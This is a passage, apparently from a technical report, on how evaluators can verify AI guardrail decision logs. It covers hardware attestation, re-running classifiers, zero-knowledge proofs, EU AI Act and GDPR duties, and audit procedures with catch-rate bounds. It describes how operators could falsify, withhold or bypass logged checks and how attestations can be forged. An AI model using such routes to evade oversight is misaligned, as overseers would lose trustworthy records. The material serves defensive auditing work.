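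A signing key that exists only inside the isolated environment would reduce the number of attestations needed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a key for a system that helps a public agency score grant applications. The program creates the key when it starts, and the attestation certifies it. A guardrail could use its key to sign every decision record until it next restarts, so it would need only one attestation per launch.

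In Bicakci's design, each signed bundle contains hashes of the application and the output, the program's measurement, and a time from an independent authority. The agency writes the bundles to a Merkle-tree log, so an auditor can detect later changes. It also publishes the approved measurements before any evaluation begins. Otherwise, an operator could run an altered guardrail in March and add its measurement to the approved list in April.

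*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that forwards users' requests to AI models. The user's software accepts a measurement only after verifying that a public log contains it, so the operator cannot show different users different measurements. The forwarding software's build is also reproducible, so anyone who compiles the source code gets the same measurement. Without this, an evaluator could read the source code but not know whether it matched the program that ran.

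An operator might also present an old attestation as new. Sokolov prevents this by having the verifier choose a fresh random number, which the platform includes in the signed data. In a small test, the verifier accepted a genuine attestation and rejected three others, which had been replayed, given a changed model fingerprint, and given a forged outcome, respectively. Sokolov used a software emulation of a security chip and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint, so the test shows the protocol can work but not that any real hardware is secure. An evaluator could not supply a new number for each of 100,000 requests, but could send one every hour.

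Even if every record has a valid attestation, a request that bypassed the attested program would have left neither a record nor an attestation.

### Running the guardrail again

An evaluator can also test a record without special hardware. The operator supplies classifier 4.2 and the stored request. The evaluator checks that the request matches the input hash in the record, then runs the classifier and compares the new score with the recorded one.

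A later re-run by itself shows only what the guardrail would have decided. The evidence is stronger if a witness countersigned a root covering the record at the time. A countersignature at 09:27, for example, shows that the recorded score existed by then. If thousands of such scores match the re-run, the operator almost certainly used classifier 4.2 or something very close to it. The match still doesn't show that the application waited for the verdict or obeyed it.

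Repeating a computation exactly is harder when the guardrail is a language model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same input, run 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. If the threshold is 0.80, such a small change could reverse the verdict on a score of almost exactly 0.80, but not on a score of 0.91. The evaluator should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts, and not treat a few reversals near the threshold as evidence of falsification.

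Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that allows for these differences. The operator and the evaluator use the same random seed, and the evaluator measures how far each recorded token departs from the one the re-run would have produced. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 output tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers.

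A guardrail's verdict may be only a token or two, so an evaluator would have to combine many records. Even then, the test may be less sensitive than on ordinary text, because different models often give the same verdict. A second method by the same researchers needs only two output tokens, but the operator has to save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values when the model makes the decision.

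Exact repetition is possible if the operator records enough about the original run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained identical results, bit for bit, by fixing these conditions:

- the type of processor and the software versions
- the number format and the way the model was split across processors
- the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together

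Only the batch size changes between passes through the model, so the operator has to record only one extra number per pass. A language model makes a separate pass for each token it generates, so a verdict of one or two tokens would add only one or two numbers to a record. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so an auditor would not have to see them. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the results of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU, which could let an evaluator check a record without the same hardware.

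Operators can instead force the additions into a fixed order. Cankaya cites an earlier method that did this but reduced throughput by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that makes a model's outputs repeatable only for selected tasks, such as audits, so that other requests avoid the slowdown.

None of these methods works if the evaluator cannot get the model. When a guardrail calls another company's model, that company may refuse to share it, or may have replaced it by the time of the audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the company prove how closely its responses match the claimed model, without proving exact execution. These proofs would expose a substituted model over a large number of requests, but the company has to agree to produce them.

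### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An operator could commit to its classifier's weights, the numbers the classifier learned in training, and then prove that those weights give the recorded score for a request. The evaluator would not need to see the weights, run the classifier or trust a hardware maker.

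The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to verify it. Llama-2-7B is about the size of the content guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested. At 388 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 449 days to prove all 100,000 decisions in the running example.

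An evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample after the operator has committed to the whole log. Proving 100 decisions would take about 11 hours. If 1% of the records were false, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If only 80 of the 100,000 were false, the chance would be about 8%.

The same paper presents a much faster protocol, which takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12 milliseconds to verify it. But its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 MB each, and its guarantee is weaker because it relies on assumptions about how well different models can be told apart rather than on cryptographic assumptions.

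A zero-knowledge proof may also cover a slightly different guardrail from the one in use. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which these proof systems handle very inefficiently. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Operators therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, and the converted model can give different scores. Unless the operator also uses the converted model for live requests, a valid proof does not establish that the live guardrail gave the recorded score.

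Smaller or rule-based guardrails may become practical to prove sooner. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) refers to companion work that claims compact proofs for agent guardrails based on automated reasoning, with over 99% accuracy.

The three methods compare as follows:

| | Attestation | Re-running | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can check | Which program produced the record | Whether the named guardrail gives the recorded score | Whether the committed model gives the recorded score |
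| What the evaluator relies on | The platform and the measured code | A genuine copy of the guardrail and the stored requests | The proof system and a faithful conversion of the model |
| Work for 100,000 decisions | 2.7 hours if each has its own attestation | One extra run of each request | About 449 days on one machine |

### Attesting the evaluation itself

An attested guardrail may still perform badly, so an evaluator also needs trustworthy test results. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside an isolated environment, so the auditor does not have to see the model's weights or show its developer the test questions.

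Both sides check the environment's attestation, then send their encrypted material to the environment. The program inside runs the auditor's test on the model and produces one overall result. The platform signs an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the program publishes this attestation in a public log. Later, a user can receive an attestation with each response, showing that the response came from the model with that test result.

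An auditor could measure the catch rate of guardrail classifier 4.2 this way, then check that the decision records for March contain its hash. This would connect the test result to the live decisions. But a high score on the auditor's questions would not guarantee the same catch rate on real requests.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, because memory was limited. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

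The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for an ordinary server with the same computing power and $0.12 for a GPU. At those prices, the prototype was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper puts this ratio at 21.7, which matches the ordinary server instead. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using GPUs that support isolation to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU computing. They say an alternative that uses zero-knowledge proofs for model evaluations is orders of magnitude slower than their method.

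The prototype also processed only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. That speed may be acceptable for an audit but not for a guardrail that has to answer while a user waits. An operator with similar hardware would have to use a smaller guardrail model or call an outside service.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts an AI auditor inside an isolated environment. The auditor can inspect private files but can answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It links the files it reads and its exchanges with the owner's system in a signed hash chain. Rowstron tested this on the code behind 21 computer science papers. A regulator could use the same arrangement to ask about a guardrail log without seeing users' messages, but the accuracy of the answers would still depend on the operator supplying a true log.

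Rowstron's auditor can either run on a small model inside the environment or send material to a more capable outside model, whose provider the parties must then trust.

### What an evaluator still has to trust

Sokolov acknowledges that evaluators who rely on attestation still have to trust someone, though not the same party as before. With Nitro Enclaves, the evaluator has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe.

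An evaluator who suspects the operator should also prefer machines in someone else's building. SecurityWeek reports on an attack that can extract cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD isolated environments and expose attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an operator has if it hosts its own. For one generation of AMD server chips, however, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to forge attestations.

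Someone also has to read the measured code. The core program in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* has only 851 lines, so a reviewer can realistically check it. The image that Jin and colleagues measured includes a Linux kernel and several other software packages, so few evaluators could review all of it. Most would have to trust other people's reviews and whoever maintains the list of approved measurements. Bicakci recommends that an independent body maintain the list, because an operator that approves its own measurements has a conflict of interest.

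Attestation covers only what happens inside the isolated environment. The operator's web server could change a request before it reaches the guardrail, or replace the response afterwards. A user who still has the original request and response can hash them and compare the result with the commitment to discover the change. An auditor can't detect it from the operator's copies alone, and so has to ask some users what they sent and received.

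## What do laws and standards require, and can personal data still be erased?

Operators might not build any of these protections unless someone requires them to. The European Union's AI Act will soon require some operators to keep logs, but it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. Data protection law may require operators to erase some of the data in them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

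The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. A customer-support assistant with a fraud guardrail would usually fall under neither, so the Act would not require a log of its decisions.

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. The operator in the running example is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the system itself.

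artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text on record-keeping. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against alteration, nor does it mention guardrails or policy versions.

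The appliedAI Institute says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and that this depends on the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. A blocked attempt to misuse a high-risk system is probably relevant to identifying a risk, but the provider is the first to judge whether it is. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The human override field in a guardrail log would capture some of these problems.

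Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. This minimum log leaves out inputs that produced no match, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out how often the system failed to recognise someone. Similarly, a guardrail log that records only blocks doesn't show how often the guardrail failed to block something it should have.

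Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires them to keep.

The words "under their control" matter when a deployer rents its system, because the supplier may keep the logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system often outlasts the contract with that supplier. Services Australia learned of an OpenAI agent's access after 84 days, well within the six-month limit, but six months is short for some audits. An auditor who arrived in December to examine the March log might find that the operator had lawfully deleted it by the end of September.

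None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

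From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the introductory text, these safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, and can include "runtime prompt guardrails". A provider that relies on a guardrail as its safeguard will need evidence that it works, a year before the first logging duties apply.

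### What the standards add

A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two standards on logging were still in preparation in June 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, while prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act.

| Document | Status | Protection of the log |
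|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft approved for production; "under publication" in mid-2026 | Secure storage, backups, access rights |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 | A clause on "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy" |
| Agent Audit Trail | One person's draft; the March 2026 version was due to expire on 29 September 2026 | Hash chain required, signatures optional |

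ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists user requests, their outcomes and potential attacks among the events that should trigger logging. These would cover much of what a guardrail does. The draft also has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could help reveal that someone had switched it off.

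VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, describes protecting logs as controlling who may read, write or delete them. An outside party can have access only if it guarantees the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. These controls guard against a careless auditor but do little about a dishonest operator, because the operator normally decides who gets access.

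The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a guardrail check that should have run but didn't could be an event to log. Traceability means that an authority or provider can use the logs to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If harm is irreversible, the operator must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

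The Agent Audit Trail is the only one of the three known to prescribe a hash chain, but it has no official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force lets anyone submit a draft and says people should cite drafts only as "work in progress". Sharif also writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The adopted article does not contain that requirement, and the date the draft gives for when the article starts to apply, August 2026, is out of date.

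AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires logging the system's activity to support incident investigation and auditing. Like Article 12, it bases this requirement on the logs' purpose.

### Should the law require tamper evidence?

Racioppi argues that the decisive question under Article 12 is whether someone other than the operator can verify that the log is complete and unaltered. Protecting logs this way adds little overhead, judging by the prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues. If the law lets operators choose whether to protect their logs, those with the worst results have the least reason to do so.

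There are practical reasons not to prescribe a technique. The ISO/IEC draft points out that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down, and that developers often can't know what is important to log until the system is running. A law could also prescribe a technique that is weaker than it looks. If the law required only a hash chain, an operator could rewrite the whole chain and still comply.

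Laws can also penalize companies for misleading a regulator. For systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, the Omnibus allows daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company give correct and complete answers in an inspection. But the threat of a penalty deters a company from giving false answers only if it thinks the regulator might find out, and an editable log makes false answers harder to detect.

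US securities law is more specific about how records must be protected. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 covers records that brokers must keep, not guardrail logs. From 1997, it required brokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the rule was amended in 2022, brokers can instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion and can re-create the original record.

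Under the audit-trail option, a broker that deleted 80 records would have to be able to recover them, so an auditor could still calculate the correct rate. But the broker runs the audit trail, so the trail is only as trustworthy as the broker. Write-once storage has a similar weakness when the firm chooses which records to store. Neither option requires an outsider to hold a copy of the log's head.

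EU law encourages the use of qualified timestamps on logs but doesn't require it. Racioppi notes that a qualified timestamp, issued by a provider that meets certain legal requirements, gives the data a presumption of integrity. The other side then has to prove that someone altered the log. Given the Horizon cases, courts should presume only that the data haven't changed since the timestamp, not that they were true in the first place.

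A rule for high-risk systems would probably do more good by requiring someone outside the operator's control to hold enough evidence to detect later changes to the log than by prescribing a technique. The rule would also need to allow personal data to be erased.

### Why erasure conflicts with a protected log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A guardrail log can contain a customer's messages, account number or health details. If the operator deletes a message from a record, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record, just as it would if the operator had altered the record to hide a mistake.

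Sharif's draft replaces the content of a deleted record with a "tombstone" that preserves the chain. This works only if the tombstone includes the original record's hash and the verifier uses that hash instead of computing one from the tombstone. The auditor can then see that a record is missing, but not whether the operator had a good reason to remove it.

Keeping personal content out of the chain from the beginning is easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues separate each event's full content from a small record that contains a hash of that content, the time and other basic information. They build the chain and the Merkle tree only from the small records, so deleting the content leaves every proof intact.

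They also leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. This reduces the personal data in the log but can remove valuable evidence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' raw reasoning to judge their motives.

### Why a plain hash may not hide a message

Sharif's format stores a plain hash of each input to avoid storing the input itself. This hides a long, unusual message well, but not a short and predictable one. If a customer writes, "My account number is 40718263," someone who guesses the form of the sentence has only 100 million eight-digit numbers to try. At a million hashes a second, they would find the right one in under two minutes. Plain hashes also reveal when two people sent exactly the same message.

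A salted hash prevents this. Before hashing the message x, the software generates a long random value, the salt s, and stores this commitment in the log:

c = H(s, x)

The operator keeps s and x somewhere else. If an auditor needs the message, the operator provides both, and the auditor recomputes c. If the operator has to erase the message, it destroys every copy of both. After that, even someone who guesses the message correctly can't confirm the guess, because a 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

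Each record needs its own salt, stored outside the log. If the salt were stored next to the hash, anyone could test guesses against that record. Websites often store password salts next to the hashes because there the salt mainly stops an attacker from testing one guess against many passwords at once.

A salted hash of the message doesn't protect other personal data in the record, such as an account name or the identity of the supervisor who overrode a block. Sharif recommends identifying the supervisor by a role or pseudonym, which reduces the exposure but may still identify someone in a small team.

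Even a published root can commit to a single person's data. If the 100,000 requests arrive at random times over a 30-day month and the operator anchors a root every minute, more than a fifth of those minutes will contain exactly one request, and the root for each of them is effectively the hash of one record. Nobody can remove a root from a public blockchain, so the software should add a random value to every record before hashing it.

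### Erasing a record by destroying its key

An operator can also encrypt the content, hash the encrypted version and keep the key outside the log. It can then erase the content by destroying the key. The encrypted text and its hash don't change, so the chain remains valid, but nobody can read the content.

Destroying the encryption key is particularly useful for locked storage, because an operator that can't delete a file for a year can still destroy a key that it keeps elsewhere. Destroying the key also makes every copy of the encrypted content unreadable, including any that an auditor or backup service holds.

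The message then stays unreadable only if no copy of the key survives. The operator might have a backup, or an auditor might have received the key months earlier. Someone may also have saved the decrypted message. If a future attack breaks the encryption, old copies of the encrypted message could become readable again.

The chain must cover the encrypted content or a salted hash, because a plain hash of the original message would let someone test guesses at the message even after the key was deleted. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the auditor decrypts an event and checks that the decrypted content matches a hash in the committed record. Unless that content includes a random value, someone who knew most of it could test guesses for the rest against that hash, even without the key.

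### One key for each record

The same system lets an auditor read selected records without opening the whole log. It derives keys in two steps from a master secret. An epoch is one batch of events, and HKDF is a standard one-way function for producing new keys from old ones:

K(t) = HKDF(master, epoch t)

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), event i)

The software encrypts each event i with a separate key, k(t, i). If an auditor wants to examine three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. The auditor decrypts those events, checks their content against the committed hashes, and checks the Merkle proofs. The three keys don't help the auditor calculate any others, because nobody can derive K(t) from k(t, i).

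The protection weakens if a court orders the operator to hand over K(t), because the recipient can then derive the key for every event in that batch. With batches of 100, a dispute about one customer's request could expose up to 99 unrelated events. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work.

The design works less well for erasure. If the operator destroys k(t, i), it can derive the key again from K(t) or the master secret. Destroying those would make many other records unreadable. The operator therefore has to delete the encrypted content, and it can still read any copy it misses.

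Independent random keys solve this problem. At 32 bytes each, keys for all 100,000 records would take up only 3.2 MB. The operator could instead use one key per customer and erase all of a customer's messages by destroying that key. But it then couldn't disclose one of those messages to an auditor without giving access to the rest.

In either design, the verdict, score and policy version should stay unencrypted where possible. Otherwise an auditor would need all 100,000 keys just to count the blocks.

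### Proving that the operator deleted only what it was allowed to delete

Crosby and Wallach's method for tamper-evident logs lets an operator delete old records and prove that the rules permitted it. This safe deletion uses the same summaries that can prove a search result complete. For a retention rule, the summary included in each hash of the Merkle tree could be the latest date until which the operator must keep any record beneath it.

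Suppose a small tree has four records:

| Record | Keep until |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 September 2026 |
| 2 | 15 September 2026 |
| 3 | 20 September 2026 |
| 4 | 1 March 2027 |

On 1 October, the operator can delete records 1 and 2 but keeps their combined hash, H12, and its summary date of 15 September. If an auditor asks for record 2, the operator shows H12, the date and the path to the root. The auditor can then see that no record under H12 still had to be kept. The operator can also delete record 3, keeping its hash and date, but record 4 has to stay, as the date in its summary shows. Changing record 4's date to September would change the root.

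The proof depends on the operator having written the correct dates. A dishonest operator could give the likely misses a short retention period, or give a summary an earlier date than the records beneath it support. An auditor can find either problem only by checking a sample before the records expire.

Individual erasure requests are harder to fit in, because the operator doesn't know which customers will later ask for erasure when it writes the log. If it erases the content of record 48,213 at a customer's request, it can append a new record of the erasure and the reason for it, as Racioppi recommends for corrections generally. To show that the customer asked, it would have to keep the request, which is also personal data. An independent person could check each request and sign the deletion record, so that the evaluator would not have to rely on the operator's word.

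### What the law has not settled

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, in Articles 19 and 26(6), applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data protection law. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where the organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to bring or defend a legal claim. An operator of a high-risk system that receives an erasure request in the third month could therefore find legal support for either erasing the data or keeping it.

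The German data protection site datenschutz notizen calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that the operator needs to keep the full text of every message that long. An operator whose system is not high-risk can't rely on the Act's retention duty.

It is also uncertain whether what remains after an erasure is still personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with identifying details replaced by codes are not always personal data for every holder. Much depends on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. A salted hash might therefore be personal data for an operator that still has the salt but not for a witness that never had it. If every copy of the salt and the message is gone, there is a good argument that the hash is no longer personal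 data for anyone. But an operator may struggle to prove that no copy survives, and a regulator may not accept destroying a key as equivalent to deleting the data. Sharif, the draft's author, describes tombstones as compatible with the GDPR, but that description is not a legal ruling.

### What the evaluator loses

Suppose the operator has properly erased the message behind record 48,213, including its salt, but kept the other fields. An auditor can still make some of the usual checks:

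| Question | Can the auditor still check it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the remaining record? | Yes |
| Does a score of 0.91 require a block under policy 17? | Yes |
| Does classifier 4.2 really give this message 0.91? | No |
| Was the message harmful? | No |
| Is a copy that the customer kept the same message? | No |

Erasing one message makes little difference to a catch rate, but people who made harmful requests may be especially likely to want them erased. Suppose the messages behind 80 of the guardrail's 100 misses have been erased, but the log still shows that the guardrail allowed them. The catch rate is 97.8% if none of those 80 messages was harmful and 90% if all of them were. The log no longer supports a single figure, so the auditor should report that range.

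A dishonest operator could create the same gap by inventing erasure requests. Planting test messages would help the auditor expose this, because some of them would probably be missing even though the auditor never asked to have them erased.

An honest operator can reduce the loss by having an independent reviewer label a random sample of requests every week and recording the labels in the log. A label such as "harmful: attempted fraud" reveals much less than the message, and it can stay in the log after the message is deleted. A later auditor would have to trust the reviewer's judgement, since nobody could reread the message to check the label.

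## How should an evaluator test a log and report what it supports?

A guardrail log from the operator is the operator's account of its own conduct, so an evaluator has to test it before relying on it. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's books and have detailed rules for dealing with it.

### What auditors must do with a company's own records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises audits of US public companies, sets out its rules on audit evidence in *AS 1105*. Under this standard, an auditor who uses information that the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them.

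Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 500, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). New Zealand's version, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), contains a similar duty. In its example, an auditor checks a list of payments for proper authorisation, and the result is less reliable if the list is incomplete.

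Both standards generally rank evidence from an independent source above evidence from the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else. They also state that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A guardrail log with 100,000 consistent records is therefore still one operator's account.

Auditors don't always follow these rules. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists the testing of company-produced information as a common area of deficiency.

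Auditing rules are also getting stricter. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passed on (PCAOB, 2025). In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500, with comments due by 15 December. Auditors would have to "evaluate" the reliability of information rather than "consider" it, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standards board. The proposal would also remove the phrase "accepting records and documents as genuine" from a related standard, although auditors still wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document.

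### Eight steps

An evaluator can apply the same approach to a guardrail log. The order matters because the later checks depend on the earlier ones.

| Step | What a failure means | Innocent causes to exclude first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Nobody can say which evidence would settle it | The operator wrote the claim for customers, not for an audit |
| 2. List who could have altered or withheld records | The evaluator must assume that any administrator could have | An out-of-date access list |
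| 3. Get heads or roots from outside the operator | The log can be checked only against itself | The operator had not yet set up anchoring |
| 4. Verify the chain or tree | The records differ from those the software originally hashed | A format change, a crash, a damaged disk, two servers writing at once |
| 5. Check the numbering, times and anchoring | Records may be missing, or someone had extra time to edit them | A failed write that used up a number, a clock error, a network outage |
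| 6. Compare with an independent count | Some decisions have no record, or some records have no decision | Repeated requests, different month boundaries, test traffic |
| 7. Check a sample against other evidence | Some records may be false | Scores close to the threshold, lawfully erased messages |
| 8. Write down what remains on trust | The conclusion may depend on something nobody tested | The operator could not obtain the evidence either |

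An auditor can't test an operator's claim that its guardrail "catches 95% of harmful requests" until the claim specifies a period, a version and a definition of harmful. A testable claim would be "Classifier 4.2 under fraud policy 17 blocked at least 95% of the harmful requests that passed through the gateway in March 2026." The versions matter because a relaxed filter threshold or a different safety classifier can make an audit result out of date, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. Otherwise, either side could choose a definition of harmful after seeing which one gives the better result.

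The auditor should ask the operator to preserve its records on the same day. According to XRB's standard, some electronic information can't be retrieved after a time, so auditors may need to ask for it to be kept.

The auditor should then get the heads directly from the witness, preferably before asking for the log. If the operator forwards them instead, the auditor has to find out how the operator received and stored them, and test whether the operator changed them. To check the full March log against a head from 20 March, the auditor can recompute the chain up to that date or ask for a consistency proof.

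### Telling a fault from an edit

If the chain fails, the operator will probably offer an explanation. Under AS 1105, answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves that a control works, and an auditor of a log should be equally cautious. Each innocent cause leaves its own pattern, which the auditor can look for.

A format change affects every record written under the old format. The auditor can run the old verifier on those records, and they should all pass. If record 48,213 fails while its neighbours in the same format pass, a format change can't explain the failure. A crash usually damages the last records before a restart, so a break in the middle of an uninterrupted hour needs another explanation.

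Clock errors can look like backdating. Suppose record 48,214 has a timestamp two minutes earlier than record 48,213. If someone corrected the server's clock, later records from that server should be shifted by the same two minutes, and the evaluator should be able to see the shift by comparing them with the times on the witness's signatures. The discrepancy is more suspicious if only record 48,214 is out of order.

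A missing sequence number doesn't always mean a missing decision, because some databases use up a number when a write fails. If that happened, the database's error log should show a failure at the time of the gap. If an anchor is late, the auditor can ask the witness whether its other clients had trouble at the same time.

If two sources still disagree, both auditing standards require the auditor to do more work to resolve the disagreement and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. For example, if an administrator deliberately edited one record, the auditor should stop relying on anything else the administrator could edit without detection.

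### Choosing and reading the sample

XRB's standard explains that what an auditor can find depends on which records the test starts from. An auditor looking for debts that a company left out of its accounts learns little from the recorded debts and should look at unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. For the same reason, an auditor looking for deleted decisions should sample from the gateway's copy rather than the log.

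An auditor may also want to read every allowed request that scored between 0.60 and 0.80, where misses are more likely. But AS 1105 doesn't let auditors project results from hand-picked items to everything else, so estimating the overall miss rate requires a random sample or a full count.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people and models notice edits when they read a sample of records. They altered 115 agent records in one place each and asked readers whether each record, altered or original, had been changed. The model that best separated the two groups flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The edits were careful enough that a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered record even with the original beside it, so clumsier edits may be easier to notice.

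The same readers overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. When three models had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported their answers, their estimates were 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor can reduce this error by noting who wrote the source of each fact before deciding how much weight to give it. The auditor should also record whether anyone re-ran the guardrail or checked an attestation, because without either check there is only the operator's word that the records are true.

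### Where the comparison with financial auditing fails

A payment normally leaves records with a bank and the recipient. Zhao points out that an AI agent's actions leave no such independent record by default. The operator has to arrange for one before the period begins.

Financial auditors can also examine every payment above a certain amount, which covers much of the money in a few checks. Evaluators can't pick out the important records in a guardrail log this way, because a missed harmful request looks like any other allowed request.

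Testing the operator's controls is also less useful when the operator is the suspect, because its managers can override controls such as two-person approval for deletions.

A log evaluator's job is easier than a financial auditor's in one respect. AS 1105 does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and they usually examine only some of them. If the evaluator has a trustworthy copy of the head (the chain's latest hash), a program can verify every record in a hash-chained log within minutes.

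### The catch rate with 80 missing records

In the running example, the log shows 900 harmful requests blocked and 20 missed, a catch rate of 97.8%. Suppose the gateway's count shows that 80 decisions are absent from the log, but the gateway has already deleted the text of those requests. The auditor doesn't know whether those requests were harmful or what the guardrail decided.

If b is the number of harmful requests blocked in the log, m the number missed and k the number of absent records, the true catch rate c must satisfy:

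b / (b + m + k) ≤ c ≤ (b + k) / (b + m + k)

The lower limit assumes that the guardrail missed every request whose record is absent, and the upper limit assumes that it correctly blocked them all. Here the limits are 900/1,000 and 980/1,000, so the auditor should report a catch rate of 90% to 98%. The 97.8% figure is correct if all 80 requests were harmless, but the auditor has no evidence of that.

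By the same method, the rate of wrongful blocks lies between 1.00% and 1.08%.

These limits require a trustworthy count of the absent records. Without one, k could be 80 or 9,000, and the log would look the same in both cases. If 9,000 misses were absent, the catch rate would be about 9%, so the auditor can't give a useful range.

An auditor can also calculate how many records could be absent without making a conclusion false. If a log shows 900 blocks and 20 misses, the block rate is at least 95% with up to 27 absent records, whatever they contained. With 28, the true rate could be just below 95%.

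So far, the auditor has labelled every request in the log. Suppose they instead label all the blocks but only a random 10,000 of the allowed requests, and find two misses. The best estimate is still 20 misses in the whole log, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 71. With sampling error alone, the catch rate could be anywhere from 93% to nearly 100%. Accounting for the 80 absent records as well lowers the bottom of that range to about 86%.

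### Wording the conclusion

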